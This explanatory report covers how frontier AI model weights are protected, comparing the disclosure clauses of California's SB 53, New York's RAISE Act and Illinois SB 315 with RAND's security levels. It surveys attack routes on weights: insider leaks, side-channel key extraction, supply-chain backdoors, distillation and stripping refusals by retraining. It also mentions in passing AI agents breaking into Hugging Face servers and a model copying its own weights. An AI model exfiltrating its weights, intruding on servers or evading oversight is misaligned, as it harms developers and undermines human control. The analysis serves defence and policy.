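# What US State Frontier AI Laws Reveal About the Security of Model Weights

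## What are model weights, and why does their security matter?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They perform a very long calculation on a user's text to predict what text should come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and a model has billions of them or more. They start out more or less random, and training changes them a little at a time, over an enormous amount of text, until the predictions become useful. Nearly everything the finished model can do depends on their final values. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

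Most of the leading American developers therefore do not release the weights of their best models. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, take up terabytes of storage, and it expected them to grow. A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes, about the whole disk of a good laptop. The estimate is uncertain, because RAND took the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 from a podcast with George Hotz of the Tiny Corp, an outside company. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, assumes about three terabytes for a model of early 2027. The size of the weights helps defenders, because several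 terabytes take time to move and can show up in network traffic, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design, called its architecture.

### What a thief gains and still needs

Training is the expensive part of developing a model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's first author, pointed out that these sums exclude talent and infrastructure. The developer also has to gather training data and work out many improvements in method. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this spending and work. Both models are old, and Nevo described costs as rising rapidly, so the saving today is presumably larger.

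Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND put the price at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes (four tokens make about three words). At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what it cost to train GPT-4.

This comparison makes the thief's position look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes the thief has the hardware to run the model. A model of several terabytes needs many specialised chips, which the thief must own or rent. How much of an obstacle this is depends on what the thief wants. Someone who wants help with a single weapon needs few answers, so Nevo's description of the computing involved as "negligible" seems fair in that case. A government that wants the stolen model to do research needs thousands of copies running at once, so its supply of chips becomes the limit. *AI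 2027* includes this limit in its scenario, where China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and, after it steals a model, its leading company has to scramble to run it efficiently. A thief also needs people who know how to operate such a system, and the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal much of it. Nevo considers these needs minor compared with the work of producing the weights.

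The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. When a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did so in 2026 after it found people using the model in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to the fact that Claude runs on a closed system under the company's control. A developer would not see such requests on a stolen copy and could not recall the file. Developers also train their models to refuse certain tasks, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training.

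Rodriguez asked Nevo whether theft matters less because a stolen model soon goes out of date. Nevo thought obsolescence hardly matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one. He granted that it matters somewhat in a contest between countries, but thought a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

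### Copying, using, imitating and publishing

Politicians and journalists use the word "steal" for several kinds of access to a model. In the strict sense, stealing weights means copying the file out of the systems where the developer keeps it, which security specialists call exfiltration.

Ordinary use of a model doesn't copy its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. A customer types into an app or connects a program to the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The text goes to the servers, which run the model and send back an answer.

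In distillation, someone uses a strong model in the ordinary way, sending it a great many prompts, and trains a weaker model on the answers until it responds much like the strong one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial, but distillation by rivals is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

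Anthropic has a commercial stake in this accusation, and its evidence is mostly its own account and network records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have since come to the same view, naming those three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China rejects the claims, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

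Even if every accusation is true, the distillers did not obtain the original weights. They trained their own model, on their own chips, to imitate the American one. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warns only that such models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Encrypting the weights does nothing against distillation, since the distiller never touches the file, but spotting suspicious patterns among customers does help. RAND nevertheless includes distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack a model's weights, because its report covers mimicry as well as copying. Readers therefore have to check whether a given document means both or only copying.

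The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers have made much of that progress without stealing weights. This could mean that they have little need to steal them, or it could show how much they want what American companies have.

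Finally, a developer may publish its weights on purpose. Anyone can then download and run the "open-weight" model, and the developer gives up most of its power to supervise how people use it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, while Claude is a closed-weight one. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper to use, and customers can adapt them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that run Chinese open-weight models. Open-weight models are also used in security work. After agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified the analysis as an attack.

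Technically, someone who steals a closed model can do the same things with it as someone who downloads an open one. The difference is that the developer chose to release the open model, ideally after somebody checked whether it was safe to give to everyone. RAND observes that guarding particular copies is pointless once the weights are public, which is why the state laws cover only unreleased weights.

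Publicly known thefts in the strict sense are rare. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, and pointed to press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Alper likewise found few known cases in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from autumn 2026 about letters from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley. Khanna asked five American companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights. That he had to ask suggests the public record contains little, which makes the short list of known thefts weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become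 public.

### Who might steal weights

The most familiar thieves are criminals who want money, and a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce is worth selling or holding to ransom. Most of them look for easy targets, using exposed passwords or outdated software to get in.

Insiders are employees and contractors who already have access. They may act out of greed, resentment or conviction, or because someone is blackmailing them. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Nevo illustrated why in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. If 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, assuming the employees act independently. The chance of at least one leak is therefore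 about 64 percent. Nobody has measured the 98 percent figure, which is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how fast the risk grows with the number of people who have access.

Competitors want to catch up, and the distillation campaigns suggest that some will break a rival's terms of service to do it. It is less clear whether a company would also steal model weights. In China's case, competitors are also harder to distinguish from the state, since the American agencies believe that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

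Of all attackers, national governments have the most patience and the most staff. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which he attributes to a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used program, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers then picked more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and directed each intrusion by hand. They were inside for roughly 14 months before anyone caught them. Governments can also write laws that help their hackers. Researchers and companies with a presence in China must report newly discovered software flaws to the government, which, Nevo says, passes them on to its cyber units.

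These groups overlap. An employee who copies model weights may be working for a foreign intelligence service, and a criminal may sell stolen weights to one.

### Security controls and the attackers they stop

A security control is a single protective measure, such as encrypting the weights, requiring two people to approve any access to them, or giving staff an interface that lets them run experiments on a model without being able to read the weights file.

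Whether a control works depends on who is attacking. An encrypted disk is useless to a criminal who copies it, but an employee who legitimately holds the key can read everything on it. An intelligence service may be able to work out the key, for example by the well-known technique of measuring fluctuations in the electricity a computer draws while it decrypts. The developer could describe its encryption in the same words in all three cases.

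For this reason, security specialists ask which attackers a defence would stop, and distrust unqualified claims that a system is secure. RAND grouped its 38 routes of attack into nine categories, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and warned that strong protection against one category gives no protection against the others. Probably only the most capable attackers could use eight of the routes, so a developer could reasonably ignore those eight if it were worried only about criminals, but not if it were worried about states. RAND therefore recommends several layers of controls, so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack.

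Weights are manageable to defend because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts them with algorithmic secrets, the know-how that goes into building a model. These secrets are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and they can leak even if the weights do not.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the cybersecurity practices they use to secure unreleased weights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists nearly the same duty in New York, where it takes effect on 1 January 2027. RAND proposed five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. *AI 2027* uses those levels to describe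 a fictional American company, and still expects China to steal its best model. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature said it meant "to create more transparency", which raises the question of whether the public can learn from a published description which attackers a developer could stop.

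## What must developers publish about weight security in California, New York and Illinois?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to publish something about how they protect model weights, and all three laws use the same seventeen words. The wording first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The seventh, in section 22757.12(a)(7), is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

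Only a "large frontier developer" has this duty. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup with a very capable model but little revenue would therefore not have to publish a description of its security, although its weights might be just as useful to a thief as a large developer's.

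### The clause, phrase by phrase

The opening words, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches", arguably require only a general account of how a company thinks about security. Two other provisions favour a stricter reading. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and protocols are more specific than a general account. The act also calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes, one of which is transparency. Even on the stricter reading, the developer chooses which protocols to describe and in how much detail.

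"Cybersecurity practices" are things a developer does, such as encrypting files or logging who opens them. The term does not cover results, so a developer that hires testers to break into its systems does not have to publish how often they succeed. The act also does not define "cybersecurity". RAND lists bribery and armed break-ins among the routes to the weights, but a developer could reasonably doubt whether the guards at its data centre count as a cybersecurity practice. The next words in the act, "to secure", state the purpose of the practices but not how well they must work.

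The act defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter of a frontier model, so the clause does not cover smaller models or algorithmic secrets. It may also miss some files that a thief would value highly. A small model distilled from a developer's best one can take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and its weights would then probably fall outside the clause even if it performed nearly as well as the original.

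"Transfer" covers exfiltration, and "modification" covers tampering, for instance by an employee who secretly retrains a model to obey a hidden instruction. Neither word covers distillation or access alone. Someone who breaks in and runs the model on the developer's own machines has neither modified nor transferred the weights. The legislature did include "unauthorized access to" the weights, along with modification and exfiltration, in its definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state.

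The phrase "by internal or external parties" is the most informative about attackers. A developer that described its defences against outside hackers but ignored its own staff would not comply. However, the phrase covers everyone from a careless intern to a foreign intelligence service, and the developer need not distinguish among them. It is also unclear whether a model that copied its own weights would count as a "party". SB 53 covers models that get around oversight under a separate heading, the tenth.

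Suppose a framework said only this about weight security: "We encrypt unreleased weights, limit access to staff who need it, and monitor our systems for unauthorised changes or transfers by employees and outsiders." This addresses every phrase of the clause. It could be true of a company whose defences would fail against a competent criminal gang, or of one able to hold off a national intelligence service. A regulator might object to so short a text, but would have to rely on the word "describes", because the clause specifies no attacker, security level, minimum set of controls or measure of effect. In its findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The clause makes reporting mandatory but does nothing to make developers' descriptions comparable.

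### Which weights are "unreleased"?

SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The word could plausibly refer either to weights that the developer has not published for anyone to download or to the weights of a model that the developer has not yet put on the market.

A model still in training is unreleased under both readings, and an open-weight model is released under both once its developer has published it. The readings differ for a closed model such as Claude after its launch, when the model is on the market but the developer keeps the weights to itself. If "unreleased" means unpublished, the developer must keep describing how it protects the weights, but if it means not yet launched, the duty ends on launch day.

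The second reading would leave a large gap, because a developer would have to describe only how it protects models in development and models it keeps for its own use. Those may be its most capable models, so the duty would still be useful. But it would not cover the models that people use after launch. The weights of those models have to be on the servers that answer customers' requests, which may well mean more machines in more places than before launch, and a thief who copied them would get the same file as before. A developer with a long gap between launches might also have little to describe for months.

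This reading has decent support in the text. When a developer launches a model, it must publish a transparency report that includes "the release date of the frontier model". "Release" plainly means launch there, and lawyers usually assume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout an act.

The arguments for the other reading seem stronger. "Unreleased" modifies "model weights", and people in the field speak of releasing weights when a developer publishes the file. The legislature also had a defined term for making a model available to outsiders, "deploy", and could have used it here. This reading also fits the clause's purpose, since protecting weights becomes pointless only when anybody can download them. Still, a developer that wanted to say less about its launched models would have a respectable case.

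Summaries of the state laws don't settle what "unreleased" means. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) omits the word, listing "cybersecurity protections for model weights" among the required subjects. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* keeps it but doesn't explain it. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), a Spanish-language account of New York's law, uses the phrase "los pesos de sus modelos sin publicar", in which "sin publicar" ("unpublished") can describe either the weights or the models.

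The ambiguity may do little harm in practice. A developer is unlikely to remove its protections when it launches a model, and if its framework describes one system of protection for all its weights, readers learn the same thing whichever meaning is right. The difference would matter if a developer protected launched models less well, or stopped describing how it protects them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but this requirement does not cover "unreleased".

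### The duties around the clause

A developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its website. The duties to implement and comply with the framework affect security the most. If a developer's framework says two people must approve staff access to the weights, for example, the developer has to follow that rule or face a civil penalty, even though SB 53 doesn't require the rule itself. This also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer general language, since a vague commitment is hard to violate.

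The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. This duty is triggered by a change in the document. A company whose framework promises to "limit access to staff who need it" could therefore double the number of such staff without changing the framework or informing its readers. If the framework had set a maximum number, the company would have to publish a revision before exceeding it or else violate the framework.

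The first of the ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a security standard. If a developer names a published standard, readers can check its claims against an outside document, which the weight clause does not provide. However, the act does not specify any standards and requires developers to describe only their approach to incorporating them. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it consults several and adopts what it finds suitable.

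The fifth subject, how the developer uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks", has a similar weakness. Controls on the weights could well count as mitigations, and an outside assessment of them would greatly interest readers, but the framework only has to describe the developer's approach to such assessments, not their findings.

A developer may disclose a little more when it launches a model. Its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework for that model. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include danger from a developer's "storage" of a model, so an assessment could cover the consequences of weight theft. The report at least concerns a single model, whereas the framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. But the law requires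 only summaries, and the developer largely decides whether to mention theft in them.

### What developers may leave out

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when the redaction is "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or necessary to comply with a federal or state law. A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. The description is required only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer that thinks the explanation would itself help an attacker can shorten it.

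These grounds affect weight security more than most of the other subjects, because almost any specific fact about a defence could help someone trying to defeat it. The word "necessary" should stop a developer from redacting the whole passage. But the developer makes the first judgement of what is necessary, and it doesn't have to clear its redactions with an agency or file the full text anywhere. The five-year rule means the full text should still exist if the attorney general later sues the developer.

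The rule also applies only to information that a developer has put into the document. A company that never wrote down how many people can read its weights has nothing to redact, justify or keep. So a framework with visible redactions and stated reasons for them may well be more informative than one with none, because readers at least know that the developer recorded something specific.

### New York

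New York modeled its law closely on California's. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the state's own bill with a text almost identical to SB 53, and legislators then negotiated a few stronger provisions into it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

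The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's weight clause word for word in section 1421(1)(g), and does not define "unreleased" either. The size thresholds, yearly review, 30-day rule and grounds for redaction also match California's.

The difference is in the words that introduce the list of subjects. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" them, while a New York framework "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. "Handles" suggests what a company does, whereas "approaches" could mean how it thinks about doing it. "In detail" also gives officials grounds to object to a framework they find too thin. The one-sentence framework imagined above would be hard to defend as detailed.

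New York's wording still lets developers choose which details to publish. A company could describe its encryption at length without saying which attackers it is meant to stop, and could then redact much of the description. Developers covered by both laws will probably prefer to publish one document, and New York's wording is stricter, so readers in California may also benefit from it.

New York also gives officials a power that could matter more than the wording. Section 1429 of the act, in the New York State Legislature's text, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to carry out the law and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include sending frameworks to the office, and none concerns weights, but the list is expressly open-ended. The office could plausibly define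 "unreleased" or require developers to name the attackers they prepare for. SB 53 gives officials no comparable power over frameworks. Its rulemaking provisions concern whether developers may follow a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's.

By the end of November 2026 the New York office had apparently made no rule about weight security. The office is very new, and its first full-time hire was the deputy director for the RAISE Act whom Hochul named in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Since then the state has opened an online portal where large developers must register, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* mentions guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Neither step adds to what developers must publish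 about their weights. Hochul has said she is considering ways to extend the law, and Infobae gives the example of an emergency switch for shutting down a model that gets out of control.

New York also plans to have a research centre at Binghamton University work with the office to review the frameworks companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The statute requires companies only to publish their frameworks, so the office may intend to use its power to demand copies, or the centre may read them on the companies' websites. Either way, people with technical training would read the passages on weight security for the state and would be well placed to notice what is missing.

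### Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Section 10(a)(7) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's seventeen words on weight security. The introduction to the list uses California's "approaches" and omits New York's "in detail". Illinois also has the same rules on review, modification and redaction.

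The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day large developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their owners. The duty to publish a framework begins a year later, on 1 January 2028. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits, with auditors who can read the unredacted documents, but it doesn't require developers to publish more about their weights than California does.

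Illinois legislators had broader wording available in another bill, which would require developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices relating to frontier models" as well as how they secure unreleased weights. The meaning of "unreleased" would hardly matter under that bill, because "frontier models" includes models that have already launched.

### Could federal law override the state duties?

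SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for weights, since a defence contract might forbid a developer to describe how it stores a model.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the weight clauses. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on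 a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and at the end of November it described a court ruling from the task force's work as still to come.

The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which covers developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold. An early draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced on 23 July would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside audits and risk transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast. A duty to publish a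 framework looks very much like risk transparency, so this version could have pre-empted the weight clauses, although it is debatable whether an obligation already in force in California is "new".

Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline under which the federal law would be a floor, overriding weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trahan may go ahead without him in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is not yet known whether the floor would include a duty to describe weight security. If it did not, the state clauses would presumably count as more protective and stay in force, but it is unclear who would decide that.

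There is also still disagreement about whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws, and for how long. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objects to a three-year pre-emption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The head of a technology trade group replied on the same panel that companies need a consistent national standard.

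The text of California's law seems unchanged since the governor signed it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), an entry in a database of legislation, lists no later action on the bill, though it would not show a separate bill amending the same sections of the code.

In Illinois, a federal law could replace the state's weight clause without pre-empting it. Once the state's emergency management agency designates a federal law as equivalent, a developer may choose to follow it, and complies with the whole Illinois act to the extent that it does. To qualify, the federal law must have equivalent incident reporting and audits and must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, but the conditions do not mention weights. In California and New York, a designated federal law can replace only the incident reports, so developers would still have to publish how they protect their weights.

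## How do RAND's security levels grade protection against theft?

The state laws require developers to describe their security practices but give readers no scale for judging them. The best-known scale is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote for RAND. They wanted to give developers and policymakers a shared language for describing security that would also indicate which attackers a system could stop.

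### From attackers to levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six in government national security posts. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, money, time and access behind a single operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a system at SL3 can probably hold off an OC3 attack.

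| Attacker class | Team | Budget | Duration | Access and resources at the start | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None | SL1: likely thwarts these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the developer | SL2: likely thwarts most of these efforts |
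| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Several months | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: likely thwarts most of these operations |
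| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of these operations |

The classes describe operations, and one organisation can run several classes of them. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable, and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. A developer that promises to withstand "state hackers" therefore doesn't specify whether it means SL4 or SL5, and the budgets of OC4 and OC5 operations differ by a factor of a hundred.

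The budgets also cover only the operation itself. An intelligence service that already has the necessary tools can reuse them cheaply, so RAND warns against judging a defence by the cost of building an attack from scratch.

RAND then compiled its 38 routes of attack, which fall into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing somebody's credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and going around that system altogether. The others are attacks specific to AI, access to supposedly isolated networks or data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. RAND wanted evidence that somebody had carried out each attack in the real world. It made exceptions for some new attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few that several experts vouched for but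 could not document in public.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack. Nevo and colleagues report these estimates as scores from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. Amateurs score above 1 on 10 of the 38 attacks, opportunists on 15, syndicates and insiders on 29, standard state operations on 37, and top-priority operations on all 38. The largest increase is from opportunists (OC2) to syndicates and insiders (OC3), partly because OC3 combines two very different kinds of attacker and RAND scored whichever was better at each attack.

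RAND scored each attack against an average technology company at about SL1, and counted it as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The scores are therefore not the chances of losing the weights. They are also rounded judgements. For example, the table puts nine attacks out of reach of the first three classes, while RAND gives the number as eight in its text and about a dozen in its summary.

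The scores helped RAND assign protective measures to levels. If OC3 is the lowest class with a score above 1 for an attack, the defence against that attack belongs in SL3. This rule doesn't account for how measures work together or the need for a second defence when one fails, so experts revised the resulting lists over several rounds. RAND calls the finished lists "benchmarks".

### What each level adds

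Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. The main additions are these:

- SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly. The developer encrypts the weights, restricts and logs access to them, asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in, and installs software updates within about two weeks. The security team may be one person.
- SL2 applies ordinary good practice everywhere. The developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system. Staff log in with physical security keys. An outside firm tries to break in before the developer treats the system as secure, and qualified people are on call at all hours.
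- SL3 starts from the assumption that an attacker may already be inside. The developer keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, prevents staff from copying them freely, and screens everyone with access every six months. An elite outside team attacks the system with staff credentials and full knowledge of its design. The developer's own security team has at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of the workforce if that is more.
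- SL4 withdraws trust from ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. The developer moves the weights to physically separate machines and limits in hardware how much data can leave them. It adopts confidential computing, in which the chip itself shields data while working on it. About 100 people work on security, with a veto over products and the power to slow the company down.
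- SL5 cuts the weights off from outside networks, except where the developer needs them to serve users. Armed guards protect the site, only exceptionally trusted suppliers provide hardware and software, and senior staff get physical protection. The system as a whole must be as well protected as top-secret American intelligence.

From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for "independent security layers", defences that should each hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because state attackers are likely to know of flaws that no defender has discovered.

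The measures soon interfere with the developer's own work. Even SL3 rules out much of the software researchers use to debug a model or study its inner workings, since those tools give full access to the weights. At SL5 the developer would have to leave a broken service offline if repairing it meant connecting an outside device to the isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

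RAND also named several priorities for leading developers and thought they could achieve most of them within about a year. These included reducing the number of people with access to the weights, setting up insider threat programmes and hiring advanced teams to test their systems by attacking them. All three measures belong to SL3. RAND found that developers had not yet fully implemented them, which suggests that the leading companies were then below SL3.

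### Who can read the weights

A promise to limit access to the weights could be true at every level, but it would mean something different at each.

At SL1, the developer gives access to the groups of employees who need it and records which account opened the weights and when. SL2 requires stricter login checks and access records that nobody can edit. However, it still allows the whole development team to have access and researchers to make untracked copies, if each copy meets the same security requirements.

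The largest change comes at SL3, where even authorised staff can no longer open the file of weights on an ordinary work machine and copy it. Instead, they can use software checked by the security team to run or train the model without seeing its weights. They can also run their own code on a machine that lets very little data out, or work freely with the weights in a sealed room from which no electronic device may leave. RAND suggests limiting access to at most 100 people for the restricted machine, 50 for the sealed room and 20 for making full copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

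Much of this protection comes from limiting released data, which RAND suggests keeping below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. A thief who used the entire allowance would need at least a century to copy the full weights. But a thief can compress the weights and may want only part of them, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful portion is at most a tenth of the full size, which reduces the century to a decade.

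SL4 extends the limit to every connection and builds it into the hardware, so a compromised program cannot lift it. RAND gives 5 percent per year as an example at this level but says the right threshold needs more research. Neither one person nor two people acting together can physically reach the machines without further approval. Staff with direct access go through checks comparable to those for Americans who handle nuclear weapons.

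At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone. The weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such hardware for AI models.

In Nevo's hypothetical example, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to 20 would raise the chance that nobody leaks from about 36 percent to about 67 percent, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance of a leak. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce the conflict, because people who can use the weights but not copy them pose much less risk.

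### What a claim to a level has to say

Suppose a developer announces that its weights are protected at SL3. To understand the claim, a reader needs to know which asset it covers, which attacker it concerns, how likely the defence is to hold and for how long, which sites it applies to, whether the protection is in place or planned, and who has checked it. RAND's definitions cover some of these six points much better than others.

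RAND is most precise about the attacker. Its definition of OC3, for example, specifies a team, a budget and a duration. OC3 includes both outside gangs and insiders, who call for partly different defences, so a developer with excellent protection against hackers but no insider programme has not reached SL3. RAND assumes that any state attacker is foreign, so a developer whose own government might seize the weights faces a harder problem than the levels describe.

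RAND's levels concern the theft of model weights. They do not cover tampering, which the California clause does, so a developer that claimed SL3 in RAND's sense would have addressed only part of what that clause covers. The levels also do not cover algorithmic secrets, which RAND took up in its 2026 report. The developer decides which of its models are worth protecting, so it should name them.

RAND does not put a number on the chance that a defence succeeds. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations, and one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most top-priority ones. The table gives the length of a single operation, but not how long the defence must survive a series of them.

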